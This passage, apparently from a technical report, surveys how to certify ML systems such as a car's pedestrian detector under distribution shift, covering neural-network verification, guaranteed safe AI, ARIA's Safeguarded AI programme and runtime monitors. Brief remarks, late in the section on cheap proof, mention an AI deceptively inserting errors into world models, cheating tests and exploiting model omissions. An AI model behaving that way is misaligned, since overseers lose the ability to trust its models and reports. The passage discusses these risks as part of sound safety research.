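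Wu and colleagues trained a generator on pairs of clean and altered images. The generator takes a clean image x and a short list of numbers z, and produces an altered version of x. Different values of z give different kinds and amounts of fog. They then fed the generator's output into the classifier. The combination is itself a network, so the verifier can check whether it gives the correct class for every z with norm at most δ.

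Generators usually end in sigmoid functions, S-shaped curves that existing verifiers could approximate only loosely. Wu and colleagues first bound each curve with straight lines above and below it. If the verifier finds a counterexample that exists only because the lines are too loose, they tighten the lines around that point and try again.

For each kind of shift, they took the first 100 test images that the classifier got right and counted how many they could certify:

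| Images and shift | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST, shear (slanting) | 76 | 4 | 0 |

On the digits, adding generated images to the training data raised the share certified at δ = 0.1 from 62.4 to 86.6 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary test images fell only from 97.9 to 97.2 per cent.

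As with the contest's slanted digits, the guarantee is only as good as the generator, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The number δ measures distance in the generator's coordinates, so δ = 0.5 does not correspond to any particular visibility in metres. They cite a theorem that a well-trained generator can approximate nearly all the shifted images in the population it learned from, but the theorem no longer applies if the new city's fog differs from the fog in the generator's training data. The company then has to establish that the generator's training data matches the deployment environment, the same problem it had with the detector. If a proof fails, an engineer can examine the counterexample to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault, but a successful proof provides no such example.

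### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Verification tools have improved since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight participating teams. The 2026 contest compared 13 tools. The runner-up's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, so such tools are evidently getting easier to build.

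Network size is no longer always the main obstacle. According to Ladner and colleagues, the largest network in the 2026 contest was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Another set of problems used generators with up to 68 million parameters that produce small camera images of a vehicle at a specified distance ahead. The verifier had to prove that a second network, given the image, would estimate nearly the same distance. This task is closer to driving than slanted digits are, though the images are at most 64 by 64 pixels.

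Architecture and the size of the disturbance still seriously limit verification. The contest's two vision transformers, a common modern design, had only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, because larger ones are too hard to verify. They classified only about 60 per cent of undisturbed images correctly. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues contrast the contest's typical networks, which have at most a few million parameters, with language models, which can have hundreds of billions.

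Ladner and colleagues also give results for classifiers that developers had trained to be easy to certify. On CIFAR-10, with each colour value allowed to change by up to 2 steps out of 255, one such network was right on 83.5 per cent of ordinary images and provably right under every allowed change on 66.0 per cent. When the developers trained the same design for changes of up to 8 steps, which are still faint, accuracy on ordinary images was much lower, at 57.2 per cent, and the network was provably right under every allowed change on 35.5 per cent.

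Physical changes are harder still. One group of problems tests whether an indoor robot's classifier keeps its answer when the camera moves. The benchmark's example movements are a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025 degrees, which is less than a car's camera moves when somebody shuts the door. The contest's only problems called "real-world distribution shifts" still use slanted digits, as Wu and colleagues did in 2022.

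Verifiers might also help certify whole distributions, since the same calculations give upper limits on a network's Lipschitz constant. In *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) propose using such a limit in the bound "training loss + Lρ", assuming that the only shift is covariate shift.

Their central proof has a gap, however. It treats two different images as having the same label probabilities, when only the network's outputs for them need be similar. For example, a detector that never reports a pedestrian has a constant output, so its Lipschitz constant is zero, and the theorem would imply that no covariate shift can raise its error. But its error does rise if it moves from empty streets to crowded ones. One could repair the theorem by also assuming that similar images have similar probabilities of containing a pedestrian, but that assumption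 is about the streets, and no calculation on the network's weights can establish it.

### Who chooses the radius

Even in a correct proof, the radius is an input to the theorem. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) adds two separate corrections to a bound. One accounts for the uncertainty from a finite sample, and it shrinks with more data from the original source. The other is the radius η, and the guarantee assumes that the shift between that source and deployment is no larger than η. More photographs of the training cities would not help the company estimate η.

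Some papers derive a radius from data, but usually to allow for sampling error. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025), which studies fairness between groups, includes a formula for a radius around the sample within which the distribution it came from lies, with a chosen level of confidence. For data with many dimensions, the radius shrinks roughly as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of examples and d the number of dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the radius takes about a thousand times as many examples, and a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels has 8,112 dimensions. Because this radius allows only for sampling error, it would be just as large if the new city were identical to the old ones.

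Defenders of the approach have two replies, both of which appear in Gokavarapu and colleagues' assumption that the radius is "either chosen by design or estimated with a stated confidence level from samples".

Choosing the radius by design means treating it like a bridge's load rating, which an engineer can certify without knowing what will drive over the bridge. If a company can tolerate an error rate of 10 per cent and its detector errs on 2 per cent of cases in training, it can accept a total variation distance of up to 0.08. This is useful for comparing two detectors, or for deciding how much more robustness to pay for. The claim that the distance is at most 0.08 is also weaker than the claim that the distributions are identical, and so more likely to be true. However, vehicles can be weighed before they cross a bridge, and it is much less clear how to measure the distance between conditions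 in a city and the training data.

Choosing a much larger radius to be safe also raises the bound on error. At a total variation distance of 0.5, the bound for the same detector is 52 per cent, which is too high for a car. Ordinary shifts can use up a large part of any tolerable radius. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a study of systems that may decline to answer, gives an example from CLINC, a standard collection of user requests. Requests outside the system's scope make up 6.25 per cent of the evaluation pool and 18.18 per cent of the official test mixture. That difference alone puts the total variation distance between the two at 0.12 or more, which exceeds the 0.08 that the car company could accept.

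The second reply, estimating the radius, requires samples from the new city. The company can sometimes get a usable estimate from them, especially if it compares a few chosen features instead of whole images. Weber and colleagues call estimating the Hellinger distance from data largely an open problem. Unlabeled images also don't show whether the correct answers have changed. *Available Guardrails* includes tests in which the correct outcomes changed while the distribution of inputs stayed the same, and comparing the inputs gave no information about how to correct for the change.

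The approach is most convincing where engineers understand the physics of the possible changes. A manufacturer may know from a camera's specification how much its colour balance can drift, and can use that limit to choose a radius. Nobody has a comparable specification for the difference between two cities.

### One failure in a billion

The problem is much worse when the target failure rate is very low. Suppose a regulator permits one missed pedestrian per billion images. Even if the detector never erred on the training distribution, the total variation bound would only guarantee that its deployment error is no greater than the distance. The company would therefore have to know that the distance is at most 0.000000001. With a distance of 0.05, the bound on the error is 50 million times the target.

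Using a different measure doesn't help much either. For a detector with no training error, the Hellinger bound is approximately 2ρ², so the radius would have to be about 0.00002. That radius still limits any kind of scene absent from training to about one deployment image in a billion. The Wasserstein bound requires Lρ to be equally small.

The bound covers the worst case, in which the whole shift falls on images the detector gets wrong. Most shifts do less harm than that, so the detector may fail less often than the bound allows. But a regulator who relies on the certificate cannot assume a less harmful shift without evidence.

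A proof that the detector is right for every image in a region X holds however often each image occurs, so the bound does not need to include the distance. The failure rate in the new city is then at most the probability of meeting an image outside X. To guarantee the regulator's target, that probability must be below one in a billion. If one kind of scene outside X appeared once in every hundred million images, the probability would be at least ten times too high.

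## Modelling the environment formally: guaranteed safe AI and its critics

A region X of images is an awkward way to describe a city, because safety depends on facts about the street that a camera records only indirectly, such as where people are standing and how fast they can move. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose describing the street itself mathematically and proving that the system behaves safely in every situation the description allows. They call this family of methods *guaranteed safe AI*. Their co-authors on the position paper include the machine-learning researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

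### World model, specification and verifier

A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its environment. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it fails.

Formally, a policy π chooses the system's next action based on everything it has observed and done so far. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. For the car, ψ(π, m) could be the lowest probability m allows that the car hits nobody in the next hour. The verifier computes or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

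The world model has the same role as Jackson and Zave's description E of the turnstile, so the verifier takes it as given. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, but someone other than the verifier has to establish that it does.

Describing the street has some advantages over describing images. If the specification is that the car hits nobody, it no longer matters whether the new city's rules class a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian or a cyclist. The verifier can also check each action a network proposes instead of the network itself, which avoids the limits on network size. Checking actions helps less with the pedestrian detector, because checking a plan to brake requires knowing where the pedestrians are, and the car relies on the detector for that.

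### Assuming that the distribution will shift

The case for a world model starts from the weakness of testing. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, as long as conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them, in which case the estimate may no longer hold. They also expect powerful AI itself to create unprecedented situations, and conclude that developers should *assume* distributional shift will occur.

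So they aim for the fourth sense of match, in which deployment lies inside a declared set of conditions, rather than trying to certify that the training and deployment distributions are identical. The world model specifies those conditions. If it allows for aggressive drivers, the proof still holds however common they become.

How much this achieves depends on the kind of world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

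| Level | World model | What it could mean for the car company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions about the world left implicit in the training data | The detector and its footage, as in an ordinary accuracy test |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network that generates video of city driving |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which developers test by checking that it gives enough credence to models people have proposed | A program that proposes explanations of how traffic and pedestrians behave |
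| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Readable equations for braking, visibility and walking, which traffic engineers have checked |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | A braking model with a proof that it omits nothing physics allows |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | A proof that the program never commands full throttle and full braking together |

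A Level 1 simulator has the same weakness as Wu and colleagues' learned fog. If it was trained on footage of the old cities, it may generate nothing that resembles the new one.

Level 5 avoids the problem, but only for properties that don't depend on the world. "The car hits nobody" does depend on it, since in some possible world a person falls off a bridge directly in front of the car. Dalrymple and colleagues expect real systems to mix levels, with rigorous models of sensors and weaker models of social behaviour.

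A "sound abstraction" at Level 4 is a simplified model that omits detail but still covers every possible behaviour. For example, it might give the car's stopping distance as between 10 and 15 metres instead of calculating the exact figure from the temperature of each brake disc. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that building and verifying such models from basic physics would take an immense amount of computation.

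### A pedestrian who might do anything

A model of physics isn't enough to predict whether somebody will step off the kerb. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, so they suggest *nondeterminism*. The world model specifies a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier has to prove that the specification holds for every one of them, so nobody has to estimate how likely each behaviour is.

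But a generous set can make the proof impossible or the car useless. Suppose a pedestrian standing two metres from the car's path may run towards it at three metres per second, reaching it in two-thirds of a second. Suppose also the car needs half a second to react and then brakes at five metres per second squared. At 30 km/h, the car travels 5.6 metres before the pedestrian reaches its path, but it needs 11.1 metres to stop. If the pedestrian is eight metres ahead, the car can neither get past nor stop in time. The two distances become equal only at about 6 km/h, a brisk walking pace.

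The company is unlikely to sell a car that drives past every occupied pavement at 6 km/h. It could leave sudden dashes into the road out of the set, and the verifier might then prove the car safe at 30 km/h. But the proof would depend on the assumption that people in the new city don't suddenly dash into the road.

### How model error accumulates

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model may be wrong, and give a simple formula for the effect on the guarantee. Suppose that the verifier has proved the specification for n steps of operation, and that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The proof applies if the model is right at every step, so the system meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

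(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.0001 and n = 10,000, this is about 37 per cent. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, 10,000 steps take less than 17 minutes. For 99 per cent confidence over the same drive, ε would have to be about one in a million. The car may do better than the formula implies, because many model errors are harmless.

The formula also holds only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If ε limits just the overall error rate at each step, the guaranteed probability drops to 1 − nε. In the example that is zero, because every drive of 10,000 steps could contain exactly one error.

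The verifier works entirely inside the model, so it cannot determine ε. The company could estimate ε by driving and comparing the model's predictions with what happens. If the model makes no error in three million independent steps, the company can be 95 per cent confident that ε is below one in a million. At ten steps per second, this would take about 83 hours of driving, which sounds feasible.

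However, consecutive tenths of a second are far from independent, and the estimate applies only to the kind of streets where the company drove. A model that omits trams may be wrong at every tram stop in a new city even if it was right at every step in cities without trams. If the company measures ε in the training cities and uses it in the new one, it assumes that no relevant shift occurs, which is the assumption the world model was meant to replace.

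The paper's other suggestion is to use Bayesian methods to infer a probability distribution over many candidate world models from data, so that the verifier can account for the remaining uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues say that exact inference is usually intractable here, though they are hopeful about approximations. Even exact inference would assign probability only to the candidates that somebody included, so if none of them includes trams, the calculated uncertainty won't reflect the risk from trams.

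They also suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. With ε = 0.0001, the formula gives 99 per cent for a period of 100 steps. If the company only renews the proof, the figure falls back to 37 per cent over a hundred consecutive periods. The company gains more if it also checks between periods whether the model still fits the street.

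### The objection that the problem has only moved

Ammann, one of the 17 authors, later collected and answered the main objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Many came from Andrew Dickson, who argues, much as Smith and Fetzer did about ordinary programs, that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. He says any guarantee will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the landing computer's design was free of certain bugs, but they had no proof that covered the physical landing, or even one that ruled out a defective transistor stopping the computer.

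Dickson's other main objection concerns initial conditions, the facts about the present from which a model calculates what happens next. Predicting how a new virus will affect a person might require an extremely detailed description of their body. Dickson notes that researchers needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map one cubic millimetre of a human brain, about a millionth of the whole brain.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests programs on randomly generated inputs, and likes formal verification in general. But in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that a developer who adds a world model, a specification and a verifier must still show that the world model is accurate enough: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why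 anyone should or shouldn't expect it to.

Moving the problem to a new premise can still be progress if that premise is easier to check, as with the turnstile's damper. A world model might contain the premise "nobody on foot moves faster than ten metres per second", which is much easier to test than a claim about the distribution of images. But this helps only if such modest premises are enough to prove something useful.

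### Known physics and conservative models

Steve Omohundro, another co-author, replied to Dickson online, arguing in part that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems because they can design new ones so that proofs are feasible. This is a good answer to worries based on the halting problem, which concern programs that nobody designed for verification. It also works for parts of the environment that people build. For example, a railway company can fence its track to make the assumption "nobody is on the line" much closer to true. But the argument doesn't help a car company with the new city, because the company cannot redesign it.

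Omohundro also argued that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary life, since the gaps in present physics concern things like black holes and the early universe. Engineers' models of bridges and circuits rest on that theory and on extensive experiments. The position paper similarly claims that the best current theories are completely accurate in certain domains. Others in the exchange objected that engineers choose their approximations case by case, using measurements, and have no general method for deriving them from fundamental physics.

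Even if Omohundro is right, physics does little to establish whether two cities match. Both obey the same physical laws but differ in their initial conditions, such as the width of the pavements, the number of trams and people's habits. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that a perfect model of physical dynamics would not be enough for safety, and that developers must infer the initial conditions from observations.

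Ammann replies that the observations need not be complete, because the model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model might put a temperature below 50 degrees without giving its value. If that limit is true, and the specification only requires the temperature to stay below 60, the proof succeeds with very little data. Formal-methods researchers call such a model a *sound overapproximation*, because it allows everything that can happen and some things that cannot.

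Ammann applies this to the virus. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one could check whether any of its proteins, paired with any protein on the surface of human cells, would let it enter. Each check involves a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius instead of a whole body. The method would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann admits that the wider system of defences built on it is beyond current capabilities. Still, it is a reasonable answer to Dickson because it replaces an impossible measurement with a large but finite set of smaller checks.

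As with the car at 6 km/h, the more possibilities a model allows, the less anyone can prove. In response to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound models can be tight enough to be useful, and asked for a demonstration project. Another reader asked how anyone would overapproximate human psychology.

Ammann concedes part of this, saying that the approach suits domains with solid scientific understanding and no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It is a poor fit for chatbots, and for problems that depend on individual people's actions, unless those actions average out over a large population. A grid operator can predict the total demand of a million households without predicting any one of them, but a self-driving car has to deal with the particular person at the kerb. By this standard the new city is a hard case, even though the position paper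 includes self-driving cars among its examples.

### Whether other strategies need fewer assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues' most general reply is that every strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. The accuracy test, for example, assumes that new images come from the same source as the test images, which is easy to overlook in a table of results. A world model makes such beliefs explicit, so regulators and other outsiders can challenge them. If it states that "no pedestrian runs into the road within ten metres of the car", someone can check that assumption by watching the road outside a school.

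But an explicit assumption can still be false, and an assumption can be as hard to spot in a long formal model as in a training set. Some strategies also require far fewer assumptions about the world than others, which weakens the reply as a comparison between them. For example, a company that limits its cars to walking pace assumes less about pedestrians than one that uses a detailed model of their behaviour to prove a faster car safe.

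Dalrymple and colleagues go further and argue that if AI systems become able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, because such systems would need them too. But a planner needs a model that is good enough for the plan it chooses, while a guarantee has to cover everything that might happen. The planner's model might also consist of billions of weights that no human expert could audit.

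Ammann and the position paper both recommend monitoring a deployed system for signs that the world model is wrong and keeping a backup controller ready. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that this, though an excellent idea, would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee. That objection is fair against anyone who promises unconditional safety, but monitoring makes sense for a conditional guarantee because it checks whether the condition holds. In the position paper's driving example, the backup system has a more modest specification and makes weaker assumptions about its surroundings, so it may still work when the main model fails.

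### ARIA's programme and its change of course

The largest test of these ideas may come from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has run the Safeguarded AI programme since mid-2024. David Dalrymple, the position paper's first author, was its first director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

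ARIA's interview with Dalrymple, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), explains a change of plan. The programme had been about to fund a team to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs. Dalrymple stopped the selection because general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA decided instead to expand the tools that such models could use. As a first demonstration, Dalrymple favoured a formally verified firewall to protect connections between, for example, parts of a power grid.

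The programme's new thesis followed in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, the programme director, writes that £18 million originally meant for training specialised AI has gone to the tools, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now begins with cybersecurity and aims to move on to systems that combine software with physical processes, such as energy and transport, before it ends in late 2027.

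Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, partly because its environment is unusually easy to describe. A world model for software can consist of the inputs it may receive and the actions an attacker can take. Ammann cites an earlier American military research programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. Success with a firewall would be valuable but would provide little evidence that anyone can model an environment such as a street.

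Ammann says the aim of verification may have to shift "from correctness to consistency" for climate, epidemics and other scientific subjects with uncertain causes. A verifier could then show that the parts of an epidemic model agree with each other and with the stated assumptions, but not that the epidemic will follow the model.

### What cheap proof changes

AI has made proofs much less work to produce since the position paper appeared. A presentation by Lean FRO (2026), which develops the proof-checking language Lean, describes how a safety check in the programming language Move was verified in 27 working days with AI assistance, against an estimated five to six months without it. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, DeepMind's AlphaProof Code verified key cryptographic guarantees of the Signal messaging protocol in a four-week project and also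 found the known flaws in older versions. People still reviewed the work at key stages, and earlier verification by the Signal Foundation helped. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* reports that another DeepMind system, AlphaProof Nexus, has resolved long-standing open problems in mathematics by itself, with every proof checked by computer.

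Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but not with modelling until too late. AI has begun to help with proofs sooner than most people expected, so the effort of proving alone no longer rules out a detailed world model for the car company. If an engineer discovers that the brakes are weaker in the new city's winters, an AI system can correct the figure and search for a new proof straight away. It can also derive unnoticed consequences of the model, such as a prediction that no pedestrian ever crosses between parked vans, which an observer can then check.

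But a better proof does not change ε. If the old method of proof had a 5 per cent chance of containing a mistake and the new one has none, the guaranteed probability in the earlier example rises from about 32 per cent to 37 per cent. All of the remaining doubt is about the world model. Ammann similarly says that, as proof search scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then have to understand and audit.

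AI can also help write the world model. Ammann recommends this in a reply to the critics, with human experts in charge, but warns against automating the work fully because mistakes or deliberate deception by the AI could enter the model unnoticed. The AI also needs information about the new city. If it has seen only footage and reports from the old cities, it can produce a consistent, readable and thoroughly verified model that describes those cities instead of the new one.

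Powerful proof search may even make errors in the world model more dangerous. According to ARIA's interview, a proof checker is harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover all cases. But the proof covers only the cases in the world model. If the model wrongly rules out people running into the road, a system that searches for the fastest provably safe way to drive will exploit the omission by driving fast close to the kerb. A cautious human driver, who doesn't rely on the model, would leave more room.

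The 2026 thesis therefore includes tools that help people find hidden assumptions, and run-time monitors that check whether incoming observations fit the mathematical model of the environment. For the car, such a check could reveal that pedestrians move in ways the model rules out, but only after a pedestrian has moved that way within range of the car's sensors.

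## Proving under assumptions and monitoring them in operation

Nobody can prove that a model of the street is right, but a car can compare the model with its sensor readings many times a second. Many control engineers prove a system safe under explicit assumptions, check those assumptions while the system runs, and switch to a simple safe action, such as braking, when one fails. A car company that works this way has to detect a mismatch between the new city and the old ones early enough to respond, but doesn't have to certify before launch that they match.

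### Dividing the proof

The approach relies on *assume-guarantee reasoning*, in which engineers verify one part of a system on the assumption that the rest behaves in a stated way. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write ⟨A, M, P⟩ for the claim that any system containing component M and satisfying assumption A has property P. For a system with two parts, M₁ and M₂, the basic rule is:

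from ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, infer ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩.

Here M₁ ∥ M₂ means the two parts running together, and "true" stands for an empty assumption.

In the car, M₁ could be the control program and the physics of braking, and M₂ the camera and the pedestrian detector. P is that the car hits nobody, and A might be that the detector reports every pedestrian within 40 metres. A verifier can probably prove the first premise, because the control program and the braking equations are fairly small. The second premise covers the network, the camera and every change in the light. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove, so they monitor the assumption instead.

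In Jackson and Zave's terms, A belongs to E, the description of the world. Their engineers established E by investigating the turnstile beforehand, whereas a monitor keeps checking it during operation. A program that timed the gaps between pushes could detect the leaking damper, but only after a second visitor had pushed the barrier too early.

### From a proof to a monitor

Someone still has to decide which measurements would show that the proof applies to the real machine. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a method that derives such a check from the model and proves that the check is correct. Its running example is a water tank that must never overflow.

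Let x be the amount of water in the tank, m the maximum, and f the flow into the tank, which is negative when the tank drains. A controller measures x and sets f at least once every ε seconds. In the model, x changes at the rate f, and the controller may choose any flow with

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.

After t seconds the tank holds x + ft. Since t is at most ε and f is at most (m − x)/ε, this can't exceed x + (m − x) = m. Suppose a 10-litre tank holds 9.6 litres and the controller runs every half second. The controller may then let in up to 0.8 litres per second, which would leave the tank exactly full at the next measurement. The same argument applies to every later cycle, so the tank never overflows in the model.

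The proof covers all runs of the model. The monitor takes actual measurements at the start and end of a cycle and checks whether some run of the model could have led from one to the other. For the tank, this requires that the flow was in the allowed range, that no more than ε seconds passed, and that the new amount equals x + ft. A theorem prover derives such conditions automatically, so during operation the monitor only inserts the measurements and does some arithmetic.

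*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study of safety rules for self-driving cars, explains how the two results combine. The proof shows that every state the model can reach from an acceptable start is safe. The monitor shows that the model could have reached the state the sensors just measured, so that state is safe too. The controller can be an unverified neural network, because this reasoning doesn't depend on how it chose the flow.

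If someone empties a bucket into the tank, the level rises faster than the model allows and the check fails. The proof no longer applies, even if the tank is far from full, so a fallback takes over, for instance by closing the inlet.

Mitsch and Platzer call full validation of a physical model "quite elusive" and aim only to check whether the model fits the system's current run. This check establishes much less than a match between training and deployment, but it uses evidence from the deployment environment, which no proof about the network does.

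Other researchers have extended the proof to the software that runs on the machine. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) used three theorem provers to produce verified controller programs and monitors, and tried them on ordinary robots. This eliminates much of the unverified connecting code in which Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs. The proof still assumes that the physical environment behaves as the model describes, and the monitors check that assumption during operation.

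### Braking on a slippery road

A failed check is only useful if there is still something safe to do. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary van. Its control program runs every tenth of a second, and the model says that the brakes slow the car by at least 6 metres per second squared. Stopping then takes at most

15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres.

One more cycle at constant speed covers another 1.5 metres, so the program may delay braking only while the van is at least 20.25 metres away. At 20 metres the program brakes, and according to the proof the car will stop with at least 1.25 metres to spare.

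But the road is more slippery than the model allows, and the car slows by only 3 metres per second squared. After a tenth of a second its speed should be at most 14.4 metres per second, but it is 14.7, so the check correctly fails. The obvious fallback is to brake, but the car is already braking. At this rate it needs 37.5 metres to stop from its original speed, and it had only 20, so it hits the van at about 37 km/h.

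Measurement error makes this worse. If each speed reading can be wrong by 0.2 metres per second, an alarm that never goes off falsely may need three cycles to detect the problem. The car covers more than four metres in that time.

Mitsch and Platzer can prove their fallback safe only if there is a bound on how far the real system can depart from the model. Without one, they consider safety guarantees impossible. They also need such a bound to cover the time between measurements, when there is no sensor data. An alarm without a bound can still trigger the fallback as early as possible, but only as a best effort.

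The company could assume that the car can brake at 3 metres per second squared or more on every road. The car would then have to start braking while the van was still about 39 metres away. It could wait until the van was 20 metres away if it was travelling at no more than about 38 km/h. Either rule covers this road, but the company now needs evidence that no road in the new city is more slippery than this one.

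A monitor also tests only the parts of the model that the car is using. While the car travels at constant speed, its measurements fit a dry road and an icy one equally well. It could brake briefly 60 metres from the van to test the surface, and would still have room to stop if the check failed. Such a test is an advantage over certificates based on old data, because footage from the training cities doesn't show how much grip this road has today.

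### Controllers that learn

Nathan Fulton and André Platzer applied the same idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. According to *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020), their 2018 method uses two monitors. A controller monitor checks whether the proof permits an action, and a model monitor checks whether the world responds as the model predicts.

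The verified model lists the possible actions and a condition for each. In the van example, a car that can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared may do so only when the van is at least 20.8 metres away. The learner can try any action whose condition holds. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) builds on this framework. In one of its examples, a train may accelerate only if the corresponding condition holds.

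A controller monitor can reject a bad action before it has any effect, but a model monitor can detect a violation only after observing its physical effect. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) points out that, in the model, the system could recover from such a violation if the fallback started when the violation began, which is before anyone could detect it. A designer therefore has to leave some margin.

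Once the model monitor's check fails, the proof no longer applies to any action. Fulton and Platzer's learner then gives up efficiency and tries to return to conditions that the model covers. This is sensible for a robot in an empty warehouse but much harder to accept near pedestrians, because the learner may need to try several actions to discover which ones work.

### What a camera network has to get right

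ModelPlex needs measurements of the quantities in its model, such as speed or water level. A pedestrian detector works on images, for which nobody has comparable equations. Păsăreanu and colleagues avoid modelling images by calculating which outputs of the network would keep the whole system safe.

Their example is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a taxiway. It uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading relative to the line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and point within 35 degrees of its direction. The simplest version of their model divides position into left, centre and right, and heading into left, straight and right. The controller can steer the aircraft straight, left or right.

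The analysis first assumes that the network can report anything, however wrong. An algorithm finds every run in which the aircraft breaks a safety rule, then works backwards to the reports that led to it. Ruling out those reports leaves the *weakest assumption*, which permits every sequence of reports that keeps the aircraft safe and no others. In the simplest version, a monitor for the network's reports needs 7 states, compared with 99 in the model of the controller and aircraft. With 303 possible reports, the monitor needs 301 states and took 82 seconds to calculate on a laptop.

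Some mistakes are harmless. If the aircraft is to the right of the line and pointing right, the network may wrongly classify it as pointing straight or as being in the centre. The controller still turns left after either mistake alone. If the network makes both mistakes together, the controller goes straight and the aircraft may leave the taxiway.

Because the analysis allows any network error, it needs no assumption about the images. The safety argument still holds if the new airport has different weather, markings and lighting. None of the certificates based on distance from the training data could provide this guarantee.

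Checking the full assumption requires the aircraft's true position, which the network was meant to estimate. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore derive a stricter assumption about the sequence of the network's reports alone. The reports determine the commands, and the commands determine the aircraft's path because its starting position is known and the model specifies exactly how it responds to each command. The monitor in effect tracks the aircraft by calculation, so a gust of wind that pushed it sideways would make the calculated position wrong.

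The monitor also interrupts the system often. Păsăreanu and colleagues tested the network on 11,108 images and found that it identified the aircraft's position correctly 96 per cent of the time when the aircraft was in the centre, but only 60 per cent when it was on the right. In a probabilistic model with these error rates, the monitored aircraft never broke a safety rule, but the probability that the monitor would abort the run approached 1 as the run grew longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. In the model, a shift in the images therefore no longer endangers the aircraft, but it can prevent the aircraft from completing its run.

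The car company could not use the same shortcut for its detector, because a car cannot calculate where a pedestrian is from its own steering and braking. Somebody could be standing in the road during any series of "nobody ahead" reports, so an assumption about the reports alone could guarantee safety only by keeping the car almost stationary. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that for some systems no such assumption exists. They suggest that other sensors may sometimes supply the true values, but the company would then need evidence that, for example, its radar detects pedestrians in the new city.

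### Combining uncertain monitors

For many assumptions, the available measurements can't show definitively whether the assumption holds. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021), each monitor instead estimates the probability that its assumption holds. A monitor is *calibrated* if its estimates match how often the assumption holds. For example, the assumption should hold on 80 per cent of the occasions when the estimate is 0.8.

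A safety proof usually needs several assumptions at once. If a car's monitors put the probability of sufficient grip at 0.95 and of sufficient visibility at 0.90, and the two assumptions are independent, the probability that both hold is 0.855. Ruchkin and colleagues prove a limit on the average calibration error of this kind of product, given limits on the individual monitors' errors and several independence conditions. With ten independent assumptions at 0.95 each, the product is only about 0.60, so a proof that rests on many assumptions can rarely give much confidence, even if every monitor works well.

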